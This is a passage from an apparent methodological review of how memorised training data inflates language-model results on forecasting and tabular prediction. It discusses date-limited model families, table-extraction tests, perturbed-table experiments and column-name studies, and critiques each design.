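With ρ = 0.9 this is 1.8 points, and the study can reliably detect inflation of about 3 points. With ρ = 0.5 it is 4 points, and inflation would have to be about 7 points to be reliably detected. The example's estimate of 3 points would then be compatible with no inflation. A control that tends to help on the same datasets as the target is more useful than several extra datasets.

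### Models trained only on text up to a given date

Some researchers now train families of models that differ mainly in their cutoffs. An early model can't have been trained on later data, and it shares its size and training method with the later models. It is therefore the closest available substitute for a copy of a later model trained without that data.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the ChronoGPT family, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. They selected web pages by the date a crawler copied them. A page copied in 2015 may be much older, but it can't contain anything written after that year.

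Yan and colleagues used a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write the questions and answers for post-training, which could have introduced newer information. But a program rejected any question or answer containing words that were not in the source document, apart from common connecting words. To check the finished models, they measured how well each one predicted company news from different quarters. The predictions got steadily worse after each model's cutoff.

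The models then classified 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price. The first test used, for each headline, the model with a cutoff at the end of the previous year, and the second used the 2024 model for all of them. A rise of one standard deviation in the models' classifications was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher in the first test and 0.330 points higher in the second.

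The difference of 0.047 points could be memorisation, but the 2024 model was also slightly better in general. It averaged 41.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 39.4% for the 2013 model. The study's main estimate is much larger, at 0.264 points per standard deviation, and comes from the regression

r = α + δ + β₁s_f + β₂(s_b − s_f) + ε

Here r is the next-day return, α and δ allow for differences between companies and dates, s_f is the earlier model's judgement, s_b is the 2024 model's, and ε is the remaining error. Yan and colleagues take a positive β₂ as evidence that the 2024 model benefits from having been trained on later events. But β₂ is also the weight on the 2024 model's judgement after accounting for the earlier model's. Two imperfect models make different mistakes, so adding the second model's judgement would improve the prediction even if neither had been trained on later events.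 Repeating the regression with two early models would show how much of the 0.264 comes from combining two models' judgements.

These models are small, which limits their use as controls for commercial ones. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest, which have up to 4 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens in date order. Its 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.2% for Gemma-3-4B, a model of similar size without date limits. On simple science questions, the scores were 54.4% and 81.8%.

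*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests measuring the effect of later information by comparing a date-limited model with an ordinary one of similar size. With differences in ability like these, a lower score from the date-limited model could easily reflect weaker ability rather than lack of exposure. Comparing an early and a late model from the same family is safer, although the result applies to that family and not to GPT-5.5.

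### The same text read by different models

Researchers can also use date-limited models to keep the text fixed and change only the model. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) does this with 429 statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. A model given a 2021 statement may have been trained on text showing that inflation rose in 2022, so its interpretation could reflect memorised information as well as the statement itself.

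For each document, the reference reader was the ChronoGPT version with a cutoff at the end of the previous year. The researchers compared it with seven ordinary open models from 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each. They also gave all the documents to four fixed ChronoGPT versions, with cutoffs in 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2024.

In a first, direct test of memory, the models had to say whether US economic growth was above 2% in a named quarter, without being given any text. The ordinary models' ROC AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.83, where random guessing gives 0.5. Scores slightly above 0.5 are not evidence of memory, because the ChronoGPT version whose training data ended in 2011 scored 0.64 overall and 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about. It may have had a general tendency to associate certain dates with growth.

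The reference readers scored 0.48, and six of the seven ordinary models did significantly better. However, those models were mostly larger as well as more exposed to later text. Their advantage over the 2024 ChronoGPT, which had also seen text from after nearly all of the quarters, was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The fixed versions could have isolated the effect of the cutoff, but they did no better overall on quarters they could have seen than on later ones, and the margins of error were wide.

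*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) uses a similar design with known amounts of exposure. It measures how much better one model family predicts a sentence from a book than another does, using OLMo-2 and Pythia, and checks whether the advantage goes to the family whose training data contained more copies. Using the same sentence for both families removes any difference in difficulty between texts, but one family may still be better at a particular author's style, so the study compares sentences only with others from the same book.

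### From direct scores to augmentation gains

Researchers have so far applied most of these designs only to the language model's own output. Zhang and Stadie score forecasts and programs, Yan and colleagues score judgements of headlines, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* measures how well models predict text.

The exception is *Reading or Remembering?*, which also measures an augmentation gain. Arunkumar and colleagues turned each reader's answers into five numbers, such as how restrictive policy was and how high the risk of inflation was. They added these as features to a conventional statistical model that estimates the current quarter's growth from monthly data such as employment and house-building. The forecasts covered 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024, leaving out two at the start of the pandemic.

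| Source of the text features | Typical error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | Gain over no text |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 1.913 | – |
| Reference readers | 1.962 | −2.6% |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 1.895 | +0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, the best ordinary model | 1.895 | +0.9% |

Qwen2.5-14B reduced the error by 3.4% compared with the reference readers, but the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 9% to 13%. Even the 2011 version of ChronoGPT, whose training data included none of the outcomes, did 0.6% better than the reference readers. The results also depended heavily on single years. Without 2021, every exposed model did worse than the reference readers.

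Text features did not significantly improve the growth forecasts for any reader, so there was no established gain for memorisation to inflate. The statistical model without text was no better than predicting the average of past growth. The reference readers were also at a slight disadvantage because their training data stopped as much as a year before the document they were reading, so recency would account for some of any difference. The study shows that a model can have memorised outcomes without measurably improving the forecasts that use its features, but the study had little chance of detecting a modest improvement.

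Kelly and colleagues come close to the same test. They used date-limited models to turn news articles into embeddings, then used these to forecast share returns. The resulting portfolios performed nearly as well as those built with models that had seen later text. Comparing these two versions of the pipeline is enough to estimate inflation in the results, but it doesn't measure the gain over a pipeline without a language model.

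None of these studies tests generated training examples, but two models from a date-limited family could be used to do so. For example, the 2016 and 2024 versions of DatedGPT could each write examples for datasets released from 2018 to 2022 and for datasets released from 2025 onwards. Only the 2024 version could have seen the older datasets, so if its advantage over the 2016 version were larger on those than on the newer ones, that would point to memorisation. However, both versions have only 1.3 billion parameters, so their examples might be too poor to raise a classifier's score.

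## Tests on tabular data: new datasets, altered values and hidden names

A good control model is hard to find, but researchers who work with tables can change the data instead. They test the model on the published table and on a version with small changes that leave the prediction task the same. A model that did well by recognising the table should do worse on the altered version. Rewording programming problems had a similar effect. GPT-4 no longer did clearly better on problems from before its training cutoff.

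A lower score doesn't prove recognition, since the changes may have made the task harder for any model. New datasets supply the missing comparison. If researchers make the same changes to tables that the model has never seen, any fall in the score there shows what the changes cost without memorisation:

effect of recognition = (fall on familiar tables) − (fall on new tables)

This is difference-in-differences again. Each table serves as its own baseline, so it doesn't matter if the new tables are harder overall. Researchers do have to assume that the changes would have lowered performance equally on both groups of tables if the model had memorised neither.

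### Getting a model to reproduce a table

Before altering a table, researchers need to know whether a model has memorised it. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt and colleagues used four extraction tests to find out. All four rely on the common practice of publishing tables as CSV files, text files with one row per line, which developers can collect along with other web text.

| Test | What the prompt contains | What the model has to supply |
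|---|---|---|
| Header | The opening rows of the file | The next rows, exactly |
| Row completion | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The next row, exactly |
| Feature completion | One row without its value in a column where nearly every value is unique | The missing value, exactly |
| First token | Consecutive rows from a random place in the file | The first token of the next row, more often than by always guessing the commonest one |

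A model that passes these tests was almost certainly trained on at least part of the file, since it would be very unlikely to guess such exact values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both continue the opening rows of six popular tables: Titanic, Adult, diabetes, wine, iris and California Housing. GPT-4 could also reproduce material from random places in the Titanic, diabetes, wine and iris files, and Bordt and colleagues conclude that it had memorised essentially all of these four. Five open models could mostly reproduce only the opening rows, except for iris. Neither GPT model passed any of the tests on five newer or less accessible tables.

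A negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one, because these tests almost never raise a false alarm but nobody knows how many memorised tables they miss. Some tests can't be run on every table. Iris, for example, lacks the column of unique values that one test needs. Row completion also assumes one standard version of the file, so a model trained on several versions in different orders might have memorised every row but be unable to predict which comes next.

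The result of a memorisation test also depends on the prompt. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat for the column names of the FICO credit data, it replied that it had never seen the dataset. When the prompt included examples from other tables, GPT-4 gave the names.

The tests detect only exact values, which is their biggest gap for augmentation. An earlier version of the study distinguishes memorising a table's rows from learning the distribution behind them, which a model can do without memorising the rows. For example, GPT-3.5's samples from California Housing matched the real correlations with almost no copying. Its samples from FICO did not match the real correlations, so it had probably learned little about that table's contents.

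### Four versions of each table

Bordt and colleagues then gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 twenty labelled rows from each table and asked them to predict the labels of other rows. They presented each table in four formats.

| Format | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Original | Nothing, and the prompt names the dataset |
| Perturbed | Some digits, slightly, along with any personal names and ID numbers; the prompt still names the dataset |
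| Task | The wording of columns and categories, and the rounding of numbers; the prompt describes only the task |
| Statistical | Column names become X1, X2 and so on, numbers move to a common scale, and words become codes |

The next table gives GPT-4's accuracy in per cent. GPT-4 had memorised the first five datasets but showed no sign of having memorised rows from the last four.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
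|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96 | 82 | 80 | 65 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 | 79 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 74 | 73 | 73 | 62 |
| Wine | 96 | 95 | 87 | 90 |
| Iris | 99 | 95 | 95 | 92 |
| *Average of these five* | 89.2 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 74.4 |
| ACS Income | 78 | 78 | 77 | 57 |
| ICU | 69 | 71 | 71 | 55 |
| FICO | 67 | 67 | 68 | 59 |
| ACS Travel | 62 | 62 | 65 | 48 |
| *Average of these four* | 69.0 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 54.8 |

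From the original format to the task format, GPT-4's average accuracy fell by 6.4 points on the tables it had memorised and rose by 1.3 points on the others. The effect of recognition is therefore about 7.7 points. Since accuracy didn't fall on the other tables, the changes probably didn't make the task harder.

The effect was uneven across the tables. Between the original and perturbed formats, GPT-4 lost 20 points in total on the five memorised tables, 14 of them on Titanic. That table lists real passengers by name, and the perturbed version changed the names. GPT-4 may have known who survived from the table itself or from published passenger lists. Titles such as "Master" are a legitimate clue to survival, but they probably don't account for all 14 points. Without the real names, GPT-4 scored 82%, close to the 79% and 80% of two conventional methods. On the other four tables, the average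 fall was only 1.5 points, although GPT-4 lost another 8 points on wine when the researchers reworded its columns.

The format also changed how GPT-4 compared with conventional methods. In the original format, GPT-4 beat logistic regression, a simple standard method, by 17 points on Titanic and 2 on iris, but did not beat it on any of the newer tables. In the task format, GPT-4 was ahead only on Titanic, by 1 point.

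Compared with the task format, the statistical format lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 8.4 points on the memorised tables and 15.5 on the others. Meaningful names and familiar units therefore helped at least as much on tables without signs of memorisation, which suggests that GPT-4 was applying general knowledge. Spaceship Titanic, another of the newer tables, fits this explanation. It describes an imaginary event and has invented column names, and hiding those names caused no comparable fall.

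Bordt and colleagues also tested the models on artificial data with no real-world meaning. With two columns, the models did about as well as logistic regression, but they fell behind as the number of columns grew. Skill with numbers alone is therefore unlikely to explain the models' results on the newer tables.

### Were the newer tables really new?

The GPT-4 version used for these results had training data up to December 2023. Spaceship Titanic appeared in 2022, and the two ACS tables come from a 2022 survey of US households. The FICO data were already available to anyone who registered. Bordt and colleagues built the ICU table themselves from patient records that had been public since 2018. GPT-4 could have trained on some of this material, so the results compare tables with and without signs of memorisation, not strictly datasets from before and after the cutoff.

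The researchers used this version because running the full experiment on the older one, whose training data ended in 2021, would have cost too much. The older version gave the same results on the extraction tests and matched the newer version's accuracy in a limited trial with the original format. This is reassuring, but a dataset may have been in the training data even if the tests fail to extract it.

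Exposure to the newer tables probably does not explain the 7.7 points. If GPT-4 had recognised those tables too, the changes should have lowered its accuracy on them and made the measured effect smaller. The uncertainty about dates matters more for the claim that GPT-4 did reasonably well on data it had never seen.

### Financial series before and after 2021

A simpler experiment from the same study used daily exchange rates and share prices. The models received 20 days of values and had to predict the next day's value. The training data ended in 2021, so the models could have memorised the values for 2020 but not 2022. The table shows GPT-4's typical error as a percentage of the true value, along with the error from repeating the previous day's value.

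| Series | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Repeating the previous value, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar to yuan | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| US dollar to euro | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NASDAQ index | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| MSCI World index | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Netflix shares | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.47 |

On data from 2022, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both did worse than the simplest possible forecast on all five series. GPT-4's error on the NASDAQ in 2020 was 0.07%. The pandemic caused violent swings in share prices that year, so this error is far too small to come from forecasting, and GPT-4 must have recalled many of the values.

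The exact size of the inflation is less certain. Bordt and colleagues give the simple forecast's error only for 2022, so we can't subtract the change in difficulty between the two years. This matters most for the exchange rates, where the errors grew by a factor of about 2 to 4. The NASDAQ error grew by a factor of nearly 19, which a change in market conditions could hardly explain.

### Withholding every example of one class

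For *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki removed every row of one class from the labelled examples they gave Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the model to label held-out rows from that class.

For example, the Iris table has measurements of 150 flowers from three species. If the examples include only two species, a method that learns its labels from those examples can never give the third label, so it gets every flower of the missing species wrong. A model that labels any of those flowers correctly must have got the label from somewhere other than the examples.

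Eight conventional methods necessarily scored zero. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris dataset and a breast cancer table, and to a large extent for the wine dataset and a table of banknote measurements. The researchers dropped all four datasets from their main analysis.

The model could also have found the missing label by elimination, without remembering the table. The study's standard prompt states that labels are whole numbers starting from 0. If the examples contain only labels 1 and 2, and the new flowers look unlike both groups, 0 is an obvious guess. A conventional classifier can't make that guess, so its score of zero doesn't rule out this explanation.

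Elimination is a less convincing explanation for the breast cancer table, because it would have worked equally well on the study's other two-class tables, such as the sonar and Parkinson's data, which the researchers didn't classify as memorised. With one class removed from a two-class table, every example has the same label, and a model that inferred that a class was missing could give the other label to every new row. For iris, a better check would be to repeat the probe on a new table whose classes are just as easy to tell apart.

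The study's prompts also identified columns by number instead of name, so if the model recognised these tables, it did so from their values. Hiding the column names may therefore not be enough to stop a model from recalling a famous table.

### Features written by a language model

The experiments above score the language model's own predictions. In *LLM-FE*, Abhyankar, Shojaee and Reddy (2025) instead had GPT-3.5 write new features for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They measured a gain from these features on data they thought GPT-3.5 had not seen.

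The prompt describes the task and the columns, and includes a few sample rows. GPT-3.5 writes short programs that compute new features, and the system trains XGBoost on each set of features. It scores each program on a validation set held out from the training data, and includes the most successful programs in later prompts so that GPT-3.5 can improve on them. It keeps the best program from 20 attempts.

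Abhyankar and colleagues tested this on three datasets released on Kaggle after GPT-3.5's September 2021 cutoff, and on two of the newer tables used by Bordt and colleagues.

| Dataset | Accuracy without new features (%) | Accuracy with them (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones | 76.1 | 76.1 | 0.0 |
| Health insurance | 75.6 | 75.9 | 0.3 |
| Pharyngitis | 65.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 |
| FICO | 71.5 | 71.9 | 0.4 |
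| ACS Income | 80.7 | 80.9 | 0.2 |

The average gain is 0.3 points. For kidney stones and pharyngitis, accuracy varied by more than 2 points depending on how the data was split into training and test sets, so gains this small could easily be chance.

Abhyankar and colleagues don't compare these gains with gains on older data, but their main results allow a rough comparison. The average gain on 19 mostly well-known classification datasets was 1.8 points. A simple comparison by age would therefore show gains about six times as large on the older datasets, a difference of 1.5 points.

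Most of that gap comes from two datasets. The features raised accuracy by 13.4 points on balance-scale and by 10 on a dataset of positions from the board game jungle chess. Without these two, the average gain on the older datasets is about 0.7 points. The median gain, which two extreme values hardly affect, is 0.5 points for all 19 older datasets and 0.3 for the five newer ones.

In balance-scale, the task is to predict which way a pair of scales will tip. Comparing weight times distance from the centre on each side gives the exact answer, so one good feature solves the problem. OpenFE, an automatic method that doesn't use a language model, raised accuracy on this table from 85.6% to 98.6%, close to the 99.0% reached with GPT-3.5's features. A large gain on this dataset therefore doesn't require memorisation. On jungle chess, OpenFE reached 90.0% and GPT-3.5's features 96.9%. Knowledge of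 the game's rules could explain the difference, but so could memorised code from public notebooks about the dataset.

The newer tables cover patients, borrowers, insurance and incomes, where no simple formula gives the answer. The gap in average gains between the older and newer datasets therefore reflects the different mix of data at least as much as the datasets' age.

Abhyankar and colleagues argue that their search for better features protects against memorisation, because it discards features that don't improve predictions on the validation set. But the validation rows come from the same file as the test rows. If GPT-3.5 recalled a feature that had worked well for other people on this dataset, the feature would pass the check. They also describe the two tables from Bordt and colleagues as confirmed to be absent from pretraining, which is too strong. Bordt and colleagues found no evidence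 that GPT-3.5 had memorised the rows, but the model did know FICO's column names.

In another test, the researchers replaced column names with codes and removed the task description. On the smaller of the older datasets, this lowered accuracy to 0.626 on a scale relative to the full method. Names helped GPT-3.5 to write useful features, but on public datasets they can prompt the model both to use general knowledge and to recall the dataset itself. Repeating the test on newer tables would help to separate the two effects, though the gains on these five are so small that there would be little to measure.

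### Predictions with and without column names

*Variable names provide priors* gives the best evidence of a real gain on unseen tables. Its 20 tables cover nine fields, including structural engineering, chemistry and dentistry, and the task is always to predict a number, such as the strength of a material. The researchers tested one model from each of five developers: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

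Six of the tables were released after the training cutoffs of all five models. Eleven others had never been public before and came from the researchers' own group or from collaborators. Two tables of tooth measurements appeared in October 2025, after the cutoffs of four of the models. Only one table, on the chemistry of hydrocarbons, was clearly released before every model's cutoff. The study therefore can't compare results on older and newer tables, but nearly all of its data should be new to the models.

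The measure is R², which compares the model's squared errors with those from always predicting the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does no better than predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The table gives the median R² across the 20 datasets for the five language models and the three best conventional methods.

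| Labelled examples | Language models, with column names | Language models, without names | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.335 | −13.4 | – |
| 5 | 0.346 | 0.003 | −0.081 |
| 10 | 0.547 | 0.311 | 0.227 |
| 25 | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.605 |
| 50 | 0.849 | 0.762 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 0.865 | 0.825 | 0.846 |

Replacing a conventional method's predictions with a language model's would raise R² by about 0.43 with five examples and 0.02 with 100. The language models had the higher median on 19 of the 20 datasets with five examples, including all six post-cutoff datasets, but on only 10 with 100 examples. This is what one would expect if the models supply general knowledge that a conventional method can get only from data.

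The advantage depended on the column names. With five examples, names improved R² in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. With names but no examples, the models did worse than predicting the average. CARTE, a conventional method that can also read column names, gained almost nothing from them (0.008 with five examples).

To find out why names helped, the researchers changed them in several ways. All of these results are for five examples.

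| Names and values in the prompt | Improvement in R² over the same values without names |
|---|---|
| Correct names | +0.343 |
| Correct names, rescaled values | +0.234 |
| Correct names attached to the wrong columns | +0.046 |
| Names from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

Shuffling the names leaves all the original names and values in the prompt. If the names had helped mainly by letting the models recognise the table, much of the improvement should have remained. Almost none did, so the models evidently needed to know which quantity each number measured. Most of the small remaining improvement came from the name of the quantity to be predicted, which the researchers had left in place.

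Rescaling is a stronger test of whether a model is recalling rows. The researchers multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor of between 5 and about 32, so the numbers no longer matched the original file. About two thirds of the improvement remained. A model could still have used memorised relationships between columns, since rescaling doesn't change whether one quantity rises with another. But for most of these tables, it would have had to learn such relationships from other sources, and that knowledge also helps on new data.

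### Textbook formulas with new numbers

The researchers also created new tables from 25 textbook formulas. In one, the model had to use the width and depth of a beam's cross-section to predict how far the beam would bend. The width and depth were equal in every example, so only the column names could indicate which mattered more.

For a beam with a rectangular cross-section, bending is inversely proportional to the width and to the cube of the depth. A beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep therefore bends a quarter as far as one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep. If f is the formula, ŷ the model's prediction, and u and v the two input values, the score is

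T = log[ŷ(u, v) / ŷ(v, u)] / log[f(u, v) / f(v, u)]

A model that predicts 2 mm for the deep beam and 8 mm for the wide one scores 1. If it predicts the reverse, it scores −1, and if it treats width and depth alike, it scores 0.

With the correct names, the median score ranged from 0.61 to 0.98 across the six types of formula. When the researchers swapped the names, the scores turned negative. With neutral descriptions, the median was 0. The researchers had just generated the numbers, so the models can't have recalled a particular table and must have used what they had learned about beams and other physical systems.

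Such knowledge can also be a disadvantage. In a further test, all five examples contradicted the names, as if width and depth had swapped roles. The models largely followed the examples when the names were not meaningful, and the median score fell to −0.86, compared with only −0.24 when meaningful names were shown. A model with strong expectations could therefore do worse on a new dataset that does not follow the textbook relationship.

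### Remaining doubts about the new tables

Three of the six post-cutoff tables are bike-share and bus records from June 2026, and a model could have learned how busy a station usually is from the same services' earlier data. Success on these tables is therefore weak evidence of how the model would do on a service that had never published any data.

The other three tables contain laboratory measurements, two on 3D-printed specimens and one on hydrogen in nuclear graphite. With five examples, the language models led the conventional methods by 0.34 to 0.61 in R² on these tables, compared with 0 to 0.32 on the transport tables. Earlier records from the same source are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the advantage. The language models had no advantage on the table from Divvy, Chicago's bike-share service, despite the service's long public record.

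The study uses the date on which the data became public as the release date, but an article describing the same laboratory experiments may have appeared earlier. The group that supplied eight of the unpublished tables may also have written about them. A model could have learned averages or trends from such articles without seeing the data. The three laboratory tables also come from only two sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent datasets would be.

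The prompts without column names still included any words in the cells, which can reveal what a table is about. In a separate test, the researchers replaced these words with codes. For the two tables on 3D printing, restoring the words improved R² by almost 0.5, while restoring the column names improved it by less than 0.1. Comparing prompts with and without column names can therefore understate how much the models rely on meaning.
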